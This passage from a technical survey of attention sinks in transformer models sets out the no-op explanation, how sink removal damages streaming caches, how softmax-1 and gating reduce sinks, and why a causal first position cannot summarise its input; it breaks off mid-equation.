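Chen and Yao tested this in models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters by adding a function that shrinks short value vectors and leaves long ones almost unchanged. Sink tokens typically have short value vectors, so the function weakens the gradient there without changing how attention weights are computed. The trained models kept their sinks but had smaller activations at the first token, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the function also shrinks the sink's value vector in the forward pass. If spikes serve partly to keep that vector small, the function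 would reduce the need for them regardless of its effect on gradients.

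## The case for sinks as a way for attention heads to do nothing

Sink positions tend to have short value vectors, and a widely discussed account of what sinks do starts from that fact. It has three premises:

1. The weights that a head assigns at each position must sum to one.
2. At many positions, a head has nothing useful to add.
3. Attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

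If all three hold, a model predicts better when its heads can put surplus attention somewhere harmless. Training should therefore produce such a place, and in a language model the first position is the obvious candidate.

The first premise follows from the softmax formula, but the other two need evidence. If the argument is right, a head's sink should shrink or disappear when the head has another way to contribute nothing.

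### From BERT's full stops to a general argument

The idea is older than the term "attention sink". Barbero and colleagues trace it to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov described "null attention" and Clark and colleagues found "no-op" behaviour in BERT, an early language model without a causal mask.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) developed the idea into a step-by-step argument in *Quantizable Transformers*. They were studying quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. A few extreme activations can ruin a quantised model, because eight bits allow only 256 levels. If activations range from −735 to 735, neighbouring levels are almost 6 apart, and most ordinary values round to zero.

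More than 97 per cent of the outliers in BERT's last layers occurred at delimiters (full stops, commas and [SEP] markers). The head linked to the worst channel gave nearly all its attention to those tokens, whose value vectors were small. In some texts it gave part of its attention to other tokens and so updated only some positions. A small vision transformer behaved similarly with uninformative background patches, although their value vectors were further from zero.

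They argue that a head can leave a position nearly unchanged only if the ordinary tokens get weights close to zero, so the sink's score must exceed theirs by a wide margin. Because normalisation compresses extreme values, they say, the previous layer's feedforward part has to produce very large ones to create that margin. They add that the gradient keeps widening the gap throughout training because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The claim that very large values are necessary can't hold in general, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues later trained models that had sinks with much smaller activation spikes, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

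Bondarenko and colleagues tested the explanation by stretching the softmax output slightly and cutting it off at zero and one:

weight = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every weight below about 0.03 becomes exactly zero. A head can then give ordinary tokens zero weight with only a moderate gap in scores. It can also give every token zero weight by spreading its attention evenly over 35 or more tokens. In BERT, this change cut the largest activation from 735 to 20 and slightly improved perplexity, from 4.49 to 4.41. Stretching the output only at the top, which allows weights of exactly one but not exactly zero, left the largest activation at 741. The outliers therefore shrink because heads can give a token exactly zero attention.

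### Heads that switch on and off

The second premise is that heads are often idle. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) built a toy task in which it is easy to tell when a head should be idle. Each sequence begins with a fixed marker, followed by characters. Most characters depend only on the one before, with probabilities estimated from a Shakespeare text. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one just before the trigger. The model needs attention only to predict what follows a trigger, because the feedforward part can predict what follows any other character from that character alone.

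A transformer with one layer and one head learned to attend to the previous character at trigger positions and elsewhere to the opening marker, which had the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, copying became worse than random guessing, but the other predictions were as good as before. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere, and call the shrinking of the marker's value vector a value-state drain.

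Guo and colleagues also explain why the drain and the sink develop together. If the marker's value vector is already small, moving attention to it reduces interference from the ordinary tokens, so training raises its score. The more attention the marker gets, the more any harmful part of its value vector affects the output, so training shrinks that part. In a simplified version of the model, they prove that the score grows with half the logarithm of training time when the value vector is held small and constant, so it would rise by about 1.15 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. This growth continues after the model has nearly mastered the task. When they replaced softmax with a function that lets all weights be zero, neither the sink nor the drain appeared.

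Large language models have heads like this too. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found one that attends mainly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but to other tokens in GitHub code. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret, and other heads may switch under more complicated conditions. Zeroing a single head also understates its contribution if other heads can compensate. Still, the result is what the second premise predicts, and it shows that a head with a sink on some text can be useful on other text.

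Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head does very little when it attends to the marker.

The sink's score seems to act as a threshold for attention to other tokens. Guo and colleagues took OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, and appended each of 128 random tokens to the same short text. In the layer they examined, the score between the final token and the sink barely changed whichever token was appended, while the scores of ordinary keys varied widely. An ordinary token therefore receives substantial attention only if its score comes close to the sink's or exceeds it. The checkpoints also show that attention on the sinks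 rose to more than 90 per cent early in training, and that the sinks' value vectors later shrank well below the others.

### Why removing a sink does so much damage

Suppose a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and the other 5 per cent to ordinary tokens whose value vectors have length at most 5. The sink contributes 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the ordinary tokens contribute at most 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. The head's output therefore has length at most about 0.30.

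Deleting the sink makes softmax divide each of the remaining weights by 0.05. The ordinary tokens' contribution keeps its direction but becomes twenty times as long, up to a length of 5. In general, deleting a sink with weight *w* multiplies everything else by 1/(1 − *w*). The factor is 2 for a weight of 50 per cent and 100 for 99 per cent. If this happens in most heads at once, later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

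This is the mechanism behind the failure of language models that lose their first tokens. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every token. An easy way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao and colleagues found that this works until the very first tokens drop out of the cache, at which point the model's predictions collapse. They measured Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

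| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Keeping four tokens from the start of the book restores the model's performance almost completely. StreamingLLM, the method based on this finding, ran on texts of up to 4 million tokens. The model can't use the whole text, however, because the method discards everything between the first four tokens and the most recent ones.

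In the last row, line breaks replace the original opening words and work nearly as well, even though they contain no information about the book. The content of the first four tokens therefore accounts for at most the difference between 5.40 and 5.60. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the 13B model only on the first token, so line breaks don't seem to have the special advantage here that they might have in Llama 2 7B.

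The damage varies greatly between models. Losing the first tokens raised Falcon 7B's perplexity only from 12 to 18, but raised Llama 2 7B's from under 10 to 3,360. Llama 2 7B needed four initial tokens to recover fully. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model spread the role over several tokens because its training sequences had no consistent first token.

To check this, they trained small models of 160 million parameters, one of them with the same learnable placeholder token at the start of every training text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.0 with only the placeholder and the recent tokens, but 1,235 without the placeholder. Removing the first tokens raised an ordinary model's perplexity only from about 18 to 28.

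The placeholder couldn't have stored anything about the text. It always comes first, so under a causal mask it attends only to itself, and its vector at each layer is the same for every text. Yet removing it did far more damage than removing the varied opening words did in the ordinary model. Barbero and colleagues found something similar in a model trained with a beginning-of-sequence marker always in first position. Removing the marker raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. So even severe damage doesn't show that a position stored content. Deleting the token removes both its share of the attention and its value vector, so the damage could mean that the position supplied a useful constant.

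### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that a whole network also benefits when many heads do nothing, because this limits what they call over-mixing. Attention adds averages of other positions' vectors to each position, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. In a network with only attention layers, without residual connections or feedforward parts, the differences between positions shrink exponentially with depth. Real transformers resist this better, but over a long text the vectors at neighbouring positions can still become almost indistinguishable.

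They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to one input token affects the vector at another position in the last layer. They prove an upper limit on this effect, which depends on all the routes information can take from that token to that position. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. In the worked example, the sink cuts the weights on ordinary tokens to a twentieth of their value without it. A route with two such steps then contributes a four-hundredth as much, so sinks in successive layers could greatly slow the spread of information.

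To see this in a trained model, researchers changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected other positions much more when they had removed the beginning-of-sequence marker. This fits the theory, but a model trained with the marker may malfunction without it, which could explain some of the extra spread.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts, although the models reached similar losses. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads with a first-token sink at a strict threshold of 0.8 rises from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 per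 cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion.

These results don't distinguish over-mixing from the simpler argument about individual heads. A longer text contains more tokens that are irrelevant to any given head, and a larger model can have more specialised heads that are needed less often. Either would produce more sinks even if mixing did no harm. The 405-billion-parameter model also has more active heads in total than the smallest model. About 3,500 of its 16,128 heads lack a strong sink, compared with about 550 of 1,024 in the smallest.

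*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. Both are needed because a sink would be a poor place for surplus attention if its content leaked into every position that attended to it. In one experiment, the researchers suppressed the massive activations and found that deleting the sink's value vector could bring the sink back. This supports the third premise because it shows that a position can attract most of the attention when it contributes nothing.

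Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, extend the idea to the network's layers. They propose that language models mix information broadly in the early layers, compress it with little further mixing in the middle layers, and refine it selectively in the late layers. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, they found that sinks and compression appear together in the middle layers, when the first token develops massive activations. They think these three stages help explain why the middle layers give the best summaries of a text for tasks such as search, while generating text benefits from all the layers.

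Compression here means that the vectors across all positions vary in only a few directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that massive activations necessarily cause it, and a simple example suggests why. If 100 ordinary positions have vectors of length 10 and the sink's has length 1,000, the sink accounts for 99 per cent of the total squared length. The collection then lies almost entirely along one direction, even if the ordinary vectors vary as much as before. Compression is therefore weak evidence that the ordinary tokens have lost information.

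The claim that the middle layers do little mixing is also in tension with an earlier observation by Barbero and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one. They remarked that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 seemed "much more active" than the others, judging by how many heads had strong sinks. Activity may differ between model families or among the many layers called "middle", but the three phases are better treated as a hypothesis than as an established description.

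### Giving heads another way to abstain

If sinks exist because heads must put their attention somewhere, removing that requirement should remove the sinks. In a 2023 post called *Attention is off by one*, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator:

weight: wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sₘ))

The formula behaves as if the text contained an extra token whose score and value vector are both zero. Three real tokens that each score −5 therefore get only 2 per cent of the attention between them, instead of all of it. If they each score +5, they still get 99.8 per cent.

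The invisible token's score doesn't have to be zero. In OpenAI's gpt-oss language models, each head learns its own score *b*, called a learned sink logit, and exp(*b*) replaces the 1 in the denominator. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's post and the StreamingLLM paper. The learned sink logit has no value vector, so it can't broadcast anything, not even a constant. Its use in released models shows that a built-in no-op is practical, but showing what ordinary sinks were doing requires a controlled comparison.

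In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained two otherwise identical GPT-2 models, one with ordinary softmax and one with Miller's formula, which they call softmax-1.

Another approach keeps softmax and adds a gate after it. The gate computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the vector at the receiving position and multiplies the head's output by them. A head can then attend to any position and still add almost nothing, because the gate's numbers can be close to 0. Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed a version of this. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants in models of up to 15 billion parameters. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tried a gate in much smaller models and also reported some of Qiu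 and colleagues' more detailed results.

| Change | Study | First token's share of attention before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-1 | Kaul and colleagues | 46% | 4% |
| Softmax-1 and a new optimiser | Kaul and colleagues | 65% | 3.3% |
| Separate gate for each head | Qiu and colleagues | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| One gate shared by all heads | Qiu and colleagues | 46.7% | 30.1% |
| Gate in models of 1 million parameters | Rizwan and colleagues | 31.6% | 26.1% |

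The first row is the cleanest test, since only the softmax formula changed. The model trained as stably and performed as well as before, so at this scale the network didn't need the sink. The second row includes OrthoAdam, an optimiser that Kaul and colleagues designed to remove the outlier activations that persisted under softmax-1 alone. They attribute those outliers mainly to Adam, the standard optimiser. Guo and colleagues similarly found in their toy task that replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser removed the extreme activations but not the sinks.

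Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with Miller's formula, and it still depended somewhat on early tokens. Its perplexity was 19.9 when the cache kept one initial token and 18.0 when it kept four. The formula's fixed score of zero may be too low for some heads, which would then still benefit from an ordinary sink. Learning the score would remove that limitation.

If heads are idle at different times, a gate that opens and closes for all of them together can't replace their individual sinks. This could explain the difference between the third and fourth rows, since the shared gate left most of the sink in place. Rizwan and colleagues report that it still reduced the massive activations, which may be why *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* lists gating among the changes that remove massive activations but largely preserve sinks.

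Separate gates also improved the models. In the 15-billion-parameter comparison, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the gated model beat others with as many or more added parameters. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to sparsity, meaning that the gates are closed most of the time, and partly to the gate making the head's output a more flexible function of its input. The improvement doesn't prove that sinks are harmful, because the added flexibility would help even in a model without sinks.

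Gating also seems to help with long texts. Rizwan and colleagues report that when Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, and the ungated model scored 31.7. Kimi K3, which has a context window of a million tokens, combines gated attention with layers that keep a running state of fixed size. According to Rizwan and colleagues, its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, so nobody has shown whether gating has the same effect on sinks at that length.

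Their experiments can't settle this, despite the paper's title. The longest test had 768 tokens, and the result for gating is inconclusive. In three training runs of the same ungated model, the first token received 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent of the attention, a spread much larger than the gate's apparent effect. The gates were also still mostly open after training, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

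Another of their comparisons bears more directly on the second premise. They trained the same ungated model either to predict the next token at every position or only to answer a question at the end. The first token received 31.6 per cent of attention when the model was trained on every position and 4.9 per cent when it was trained only on the answer, with almost the same accuracy on the question. They conclude that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where nothing is worth attending to. The result fits the argument, but the measure averages over all positions, including those that the second model was never trained to predict from, where attention may have stayed close to its untrained state. Accuracy on the question was also only about 33 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent that a model could get by picking one of the values in the text at random.

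### A small value is not zero

The main objection to the no-op account is that a sink's value vector is usually small rather than zero, and a small constant can matter. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists "implicit attention bias" as a separate account, in which the sink supplies a fixed vector that the network uses like any other learned parameter.

Small contributions from many heads can add up to a large one. In the worked example, the sink contributed a vector of length 0.0475. If all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B added vectors of that length in the same direction, the total would have a length of almost 49. If the directions were unrelated, it would be only about 1.5. The length of a sink's value vector in one head therefore doesn't determine how much sinks contribute overall. An average across heads can also be misleading, because a sink whose value vectors are short in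 most heads may still have long ones in a few.

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, the model collapsed. This is ambiguous evidence for a useful constant, although it looks like the strongest. The massive activations shape the sink's key as well as its value, so setting them to zero can disrupt the sink itself and send its attention to ordinary tokens. That would damage the model even if the constant were worthless.

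Guo and colleagues' theory offers a more specific reason to expect a non-zero value. In their simplified model, the sink has score α and each ordinary token has score 0. If **S** is the sum of the ordinary tokens' value vectors, *M* is their number and **β** is the sink's value vector, a dormant head's output is

output = (exp(α) **β** + **S**) / (exp(α) + *M*)

When **β** is zero, the output still contains a little of **S**. The output is exactly zero when **β** = −exp(−α) **S**, because the sink then cancels what the ordinary tokens contribute. Guo and colleagues prove that the model's error is lowest at this value, or at this value plus any constant that raises the score of every possible next character equally, since that doesn't change the prediction. In the earlier example, the ordinary tokens contributed up to 0.25. To cancel that much, a sink with 95 per cent of the attention would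 need a value vector of length 0.26 pointing the opposite way, about five times as long as the 0.05 assumed there.

The proof assumes that the ordinary tokens' total contribution is always the same. In real text it varies, and a constant can cancel only its average. A high score for the sink shrinks the part that varies, which may be why trained models develop strong sinks even though the theory allows equally good solutions without them. Either way, a non-zero value vector could help produce the no-op rather than interfere with it.

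A sink with a constant value can also help to convey information without storing any. Suppose a head gives the sink 95 per cent of its attention when no other token matches the query and 10 per cent when one does. The receiving position gets the same vector from the sink either way, but at nearly ten times the strength when there is no match, and a later layer could in principle use this difference to detect that there was no match. The information comes from comparing the receiving position's query with the other tokens' keys, and it concerns only that position.

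## Which sink positions can gather information from the input

In a language model with a causal mask, the vector at the first position can depend only on the first token. This follows from the architecture, so it holds at every layer and training can't change it.

### Why the first position can't take in the text

Write h(ℓ) for the vector at the first position after ℓ layers. The proof has three steps:

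1. Before the first layer, h(0) depends only on the first token. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a learned vector for each position, but the one for the first position is the same in every text.
2. In every attention head, the first position has only one score, its own. Its weight is exp(s₁₁) / exp(s₁₁) = 1, so the head's output is the position's own value vector, which the head computes from h(ℓ).
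3. Normalisation and the feedforward part treat each position separately. So h(ℓ+1) depends only on h(ℓ) and the model's learned parameters.

So h(0) determines h(1), h(1) determines h(2), and so on up to the last layer. The argument still holds with a learned sink logit or a gate, because either can shrink the output in step 2 only by an amount that depends on fixed parameters and the position's own vector.

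If every text opens with the same beginning-of-sequence token, the first position has the same vector at any given layer for every prompt, so that vector carries no information about what follows. For example, suppose the prompts "The recipe needs two eggs" and "The court rejected the appeal" both start with this token. In each of its 32 layers, Llama 2 7B caches 4,096 key entries and 4,096 value entries for the token, and all 262,144 numbers are the same for both prompts. A program could compute them once and reuse them for every prompt. They also stay the same while the model writes its answer, because new tokens come later in the sequence.

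Some models don't put a marker at the start of the input. If the first token is an ordinary word, the first position can hold that word's identity, which is at most 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but nothing about the words after it.

*BOS Summary* compared the first position's vector for each input with its average over all inputs in two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and found almost no variation. The proof implies there should be none, and rounding differences between inputs of different lengths could explain the small amount found.

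*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* treats a transformer as a graph in which positions are nodes and attention sends messages along the edges. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 999 edges lead from the first position to later ones, and none leads back. Adding layers lets information reach distant nodes in several hops, but no route from a later position ends at the first. The first position can therefore broadcast a constant, but it can't act as a hub that gathers information from the rest of the text.

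### Information in the weight and information in the value

Positions receive different updates from the first token, but this is consistent with the proof because only the attention weight varies, as in the earlier example of a head with and without a matching token. The first token's value vector, v₁, is the same for every recipient, and the weight depends on how the recipient's query compares with the keys it can attend to.

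The weight on the first token can also reveal where in the text a position is. If a head gives every token the same score, position *i* gives the first token a weight of 1/*i*, so position 10 receives a tenth of v₁ and position 1,000 receives a thousandth. If v₁ points in a direction that the other value vectors lack, a later layer could compute the position from the size of this contribution. The size depends only on the weight because v₁ is fixed, so the first position doesn't store the information itself.

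*What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio et al., 2025) makes the related argument that sinks emerge early in training because they provide a stable coordinate system for the network's vectors. A coordinate system would be less useful if it shifted with each prompt.

The attention weights may convey a fair amount of information. A layer with 32 heads gives each recipient 32 separate weights on the first token. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects a model's false statements using only the attention on sinks. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, where a change in weight has the largest effect on a head's output, so later layers could in principle pick up the same signal. When the sink is a fixed first token, the signal must come entirely from the weights.

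### Sinks later in the text

By the same reasoning, the vector at position *k* can depend only on tokens 1 to *k*. Chat models often place a fixed template before the conversation, so several opening positions may be the same in every conversation. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks at the first three positions of DeepSeek-14B, which hold the beginning-of-sequence token and two template tokens.

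A sink later in the text can gather information only from the tokens before it and distribute it only to the tokens after it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a sink in the middle can relay information for about a quarter of all ordered pairs of sending and receiving positions, and no other position can serve more, because the sender must come before the sink and the receiver after it.

Sinks occur at positions that can gather information from the input, often on full stops and line breaks. In the translation model NLLB-200, they fall on language tags and punctuation. According to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the type of token, rather than its place in the sequence, determines where they fall.

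A position that can gather information doesn't necessarily do so. As described earlier, delimiters in Llama 2 7B attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they have gathered little information by the time their massive activations appear. Those activations then make the rest of the vector, including that information, hard for most heads to read.

Wong and colleagues found sinks that form later in the network and so have more layers in which to gather information. While DeepSeek-14B worked through competition mathematics problems, tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. These secondary sinks last 2 to 22 layers and usually fall on tokens with little meaning. They are common in Qwen models but absent from some other families, such as CodeLlama.

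The feedforward part of layer 22 creates these sinks by turning their vectors towards the first token's. In 75 such tokens, the vectors were very different from the first token's before this step and almost parallel to it afterwards. Wong and colleagues also collected the inputs of 250 sink tokens and split them into their main directions of variation. When they fed the top directions through the feedforward part one at a time, the outputs all lay along the first token's direction. Because this step maps different inputs to the same direction, it discards most of what distinguished them.

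A token that becomes a sink may keep some information from the input. Wong and colleagues counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the first token exceeded 0.95, and a vector that barely passes can still have 31 per cent of its length in other directions. The length of the feedforward output also varies, and this length largely determines how much attention the sink gets and how long the sink lasts. But the sinks' value vectors shrink after layer 22 to about the size of the first token's, which limits how much any remaining information can contribute to other tokens.

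These sinks appear just as attention to the first token reaches its lowest point, so Wong and colleagues suggest that the sinks compensate for the drop. If so, they would be more like additional copies of the first-token sink than positions that collect content.

### Catch, tag, release

Later sinks could be useful even if they gather very little. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe a mechanism with three steps, named after the way marine biologists track fish:

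1. Catch: in some head, a group of later positions gives most of its attention to the same sink.
2. Tag: the head adds roughly the same vector, derived from the sink's value vector, to each of these positions.
3. Release: the positions carry the tag forward in the residual stream, where deeper layers can use it to pick out the group.

Zhang and colleagues looked for each step in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. In one head of layer 3, two sinks received most of the attention from the tokens after them. The researchers then reduced the head's output at each position to its main directions of variation and displayed these as colours. Tokens that attended to the same sink had similar colours. The vectors entering the feedforward part of layer 17 were grouped in much the same way.

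The outputs in layer 3 are almost bound to be similar, because they consist mainly of the same value vector. The grouping in layer 17 is more interesting, but it could have another explanation. Tokens before the second sink can't attend to it, so the two groups partly correspond to two stretches of the text, which might differ for other reasons.

Zhang and colleagues also removed half of the model's weights with three pruning methods. OATS, which two of them had developed, kept certain sinks that Wanda and SparseGPT lost. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the three pruned models did about equally well without worked examples in the prompt. With more examples, the OATS model scored higher than the other two. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart, but the methods also differ in which other weights they preserve, so the sinks may not explain the difference.

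Their clearest demonstration is a small task in which the model reads a list of numbers containing one separator, [SEP], and must average the numbers after it. The separator's position varies. Each token starts as a vector whose first entry holds the number and whose second holds a tag: (*x*, −1) for a number *x*, and (0, −*s*) for the separator, where *s* is large. In the example below, *s* is 100 and the correct answer is 6.

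| Token | Starting vector | After the first layer | Weight from the last position in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (7, −1) | (7, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| [SEP] | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | 1/3 |
| 6 | (6, −1) | (6, 99) | 1/3 |
| 8 | (8, −1) | (8, 99) | 1/3 |

The first layer computes scores as plain dot products of the starting vectors. The score between any number and the separator is 100, while the highest score between two numbers is 8 × 8 + 1, or 65. Every number after the separator therefore puts practically all its attention on the separator. The layer's value matrix keeps only the tag entry and reverses its sign, so these numbers each receive (0, 100). The numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they attend to themselves and each other and receive only (0, 1).

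In the second layer, the last position scores the others by their tags. The three tagged numbers have equal tags, so they get equal weights, and the untagged tokens get almost no weight. The value matrix now keeps only the number entry, so the output is (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6.

The tag marks which numbers come after the separator. It doesn't contain their average or count, and it would be the same if the 7 and the 3 were any other small numbers. The separator gathers no information from the text before it and sends out a constant. The information is in which positions receive that constant or, in the terms used above, in the weights.

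The theorem shows that a model with these particular parameters computes the average as *s* grows without limit. This makes the mechanism sufficient for averaging, but other solutions might exist, so the theorem doesn't establish the abstract's claim that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism.

*Attention Sinks*, the September 2025 revision, reports in its abstract that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges there through training. It also reports using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, to find meaningful information in the tags, such as whether a statement is true.

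A tag marking whether a statement is true would carry more information than one marking which group a position belongs to. A full stop at the end of a sentence can attend to the whole sentence, so its value vector could reflect the sentence's content and pass it on. But the sink could also send the same vector every time, while later positions attend to it more or less strongly depending on whether the statement is true. A successful truth probe doesn't distinguish these possibilities or show that the model uses the information.

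Zhang and colleagues don't extend their account to the first token. They suggest that existing explanations, in which the sink switches heads off or supplies a fixed bias, are correct for that token.

### Summary claims in models that process images

Several papers from 2026 claim that the first token carries global information or a summary of the input in models that combine text with images, video or sound. Whether this claim conflicts with the proof depends on the token order and the attention mask.

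Models such as Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision usually take the system prompt first, then the images, then the question (*RI-Prune*, 2026). In most current vision-language models, image tokens can't attend to the question because it comes after them (*Encoded but Unused*, 2026). The table below applies this to an invented input with a beginning-of-sequence token, 29 more tokens of system prompt, 576 image tokens and a question.

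| Position | Can take in, besides itself | Other positions that can attend to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the beginning-of-sequence token | Nothing | All |
| 31, the first image token | System prompt | Rest of the image, question, answer |
| 606, the last image token | System prompt and rest of the image | Question, answer |
| 607, the first question token | System prompt and whole image | Rest of the question, answer |

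The phrase "first token" can refer to positions with access to different amounts of the input. When the image comes before the question, the first token of the question could summarise the image for later tokens, but the first token of the whole sequence can't, because causal attention prevents it from attending to anything after it.

An image token can also contain a summary before the language model starts. The proof shows that the first position depends only on its starting vector. If the sequence begins with an image token, that vector comes from a vision encoder, where patches can usually attend to one another in both directions. It could therefore already describe the whole image, regardless of the language model's causal mask. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that sinks passed on from the encoder strongly affect a vision-language model's output. In the encoder's attention maps,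 these sinks receive attention from tokens spread across the foreground or background, whereas an ordinary patch receives it mainly from its neighbours. Two-way attention allows a sink to gather information from the image, but the attention it receives doesn't show that it has done so.

Some models also use two-way attention outside the vision encoder. In the robot-control model that *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) describes, the image and instruction tokens can all attend to one another, so the first of them can gather information from the rest. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) suggests that the first image token in its model, GenLIP, could serve as a "compact carrier of global visual context". GenLIP's image tokens attend to one another in both directions, while the text tokens after them attend causally, so the first image token can gather information from the whole image but not from the text. The proof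 therefore doesn't rule out such a summary of the image, but the token's access to the image doesn't establish that it holds one.

The same discussion cites Xiao and colleagues' work on streaming to suggest that early tokens in ordinary causal language models may also preserve global context. For the first token, that claim conflicts with the proof. Xiao and colleagues' results don't support it either, since their model worked nearly as well when line breaks replaced the book's opening tokens.

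*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) describes the sink's value vector as a "global signal" in Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video, audio and text. Here "global" means that the sink adds a shared bias to the output at every position. A constant vector can do this without information from the rest of the input, so the claim is compatible with the proof. The bias has the same direction at every position within a head, but its strength varies with each position's attention weight on the sink.

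Yoo and colleagues relaxed the causal mask from the layer where the sink first appears to the second-to-last layer, so that the sink could attend to later tokens. The attention heads' outputs at the sink barely changed. Accuracy rose by 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points on two benchmarks in each of two models, too little to show that the sink had become a useful summary.

Despite its title, *BOS Summary* is consistent with the proof. The beginning-of-sequence token normally holds no information about the prompt, and the paper changes the model so that it does. At one chosen layer, the first position can attend to every other token while the model processes the prompt. All other positions keep their causal mask.

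They then tested whether the first position's vector identified its input. For each of 500 inputs, they averaged the vectors at all the other positions in the unmodified model. They subtracted from each vector the part common to all inputs, then matched each first-position vector to the most similar average. At the best layer, 68 per cent of matches were correct in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 per cent expected from guessing, so the modified position holds some kind of summary of the input.

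This differs sharply from the almost unchanged outputs that Yoo and colleagues saw. Timing may be part of the reason, because they relaxed the mask only after the sink had appeared, when massive activations would already dominate its vector, whereas the *BOS Summary* method can act earlier. Ordinary training also doesn't teach the first position's query to select content, because that position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always one whatever the query is.

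The modification improved average accuracy on four image benchmarks by 0.29 to 1.36 percentage points over the best competing method. Training with it may help further. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.6 per cent after fine-tuning with the modification and 50.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run.

Other positions also attended to the first token less once it held a summary. Its share of attention fell by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and most of that attention moved to the rest of the prompt. The researchers note that their measurements can't separate the benefit of the summary from the benefit of this extra attention to the prompt. The drop fits the earlier explanation of how sinks form, in which queries learn to match a key that hardly ever changes. In Qwen3-VL-8B at least, putting content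 into the sink reduced the attention that had made it seem suited to broadcasting.

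## Experiments that tell a no-op from a broadcast

You can't tell a no-op from a broadcast by looking at an attention map, because both appear as a vertical stripe, where nearly every position's attention falls in one column. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, addressed this problem in BERT by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. The [SEP] marker took a large share of the attention but contributed little to the output. The more attention it received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

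That fits the no-op account but leaves open what a sink with a longer vector does. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) develops two diagnostics for telling no-ops from broadcasts, checks them on toy tasks where the right answer is known, and then applies them to trained vision transformers.

### Value length and rank

Suppose a position gives a sink the weight *w*, which is at least 1 − ε for some small ε. The head's output at that position is

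**o** = *w***v** + **r**

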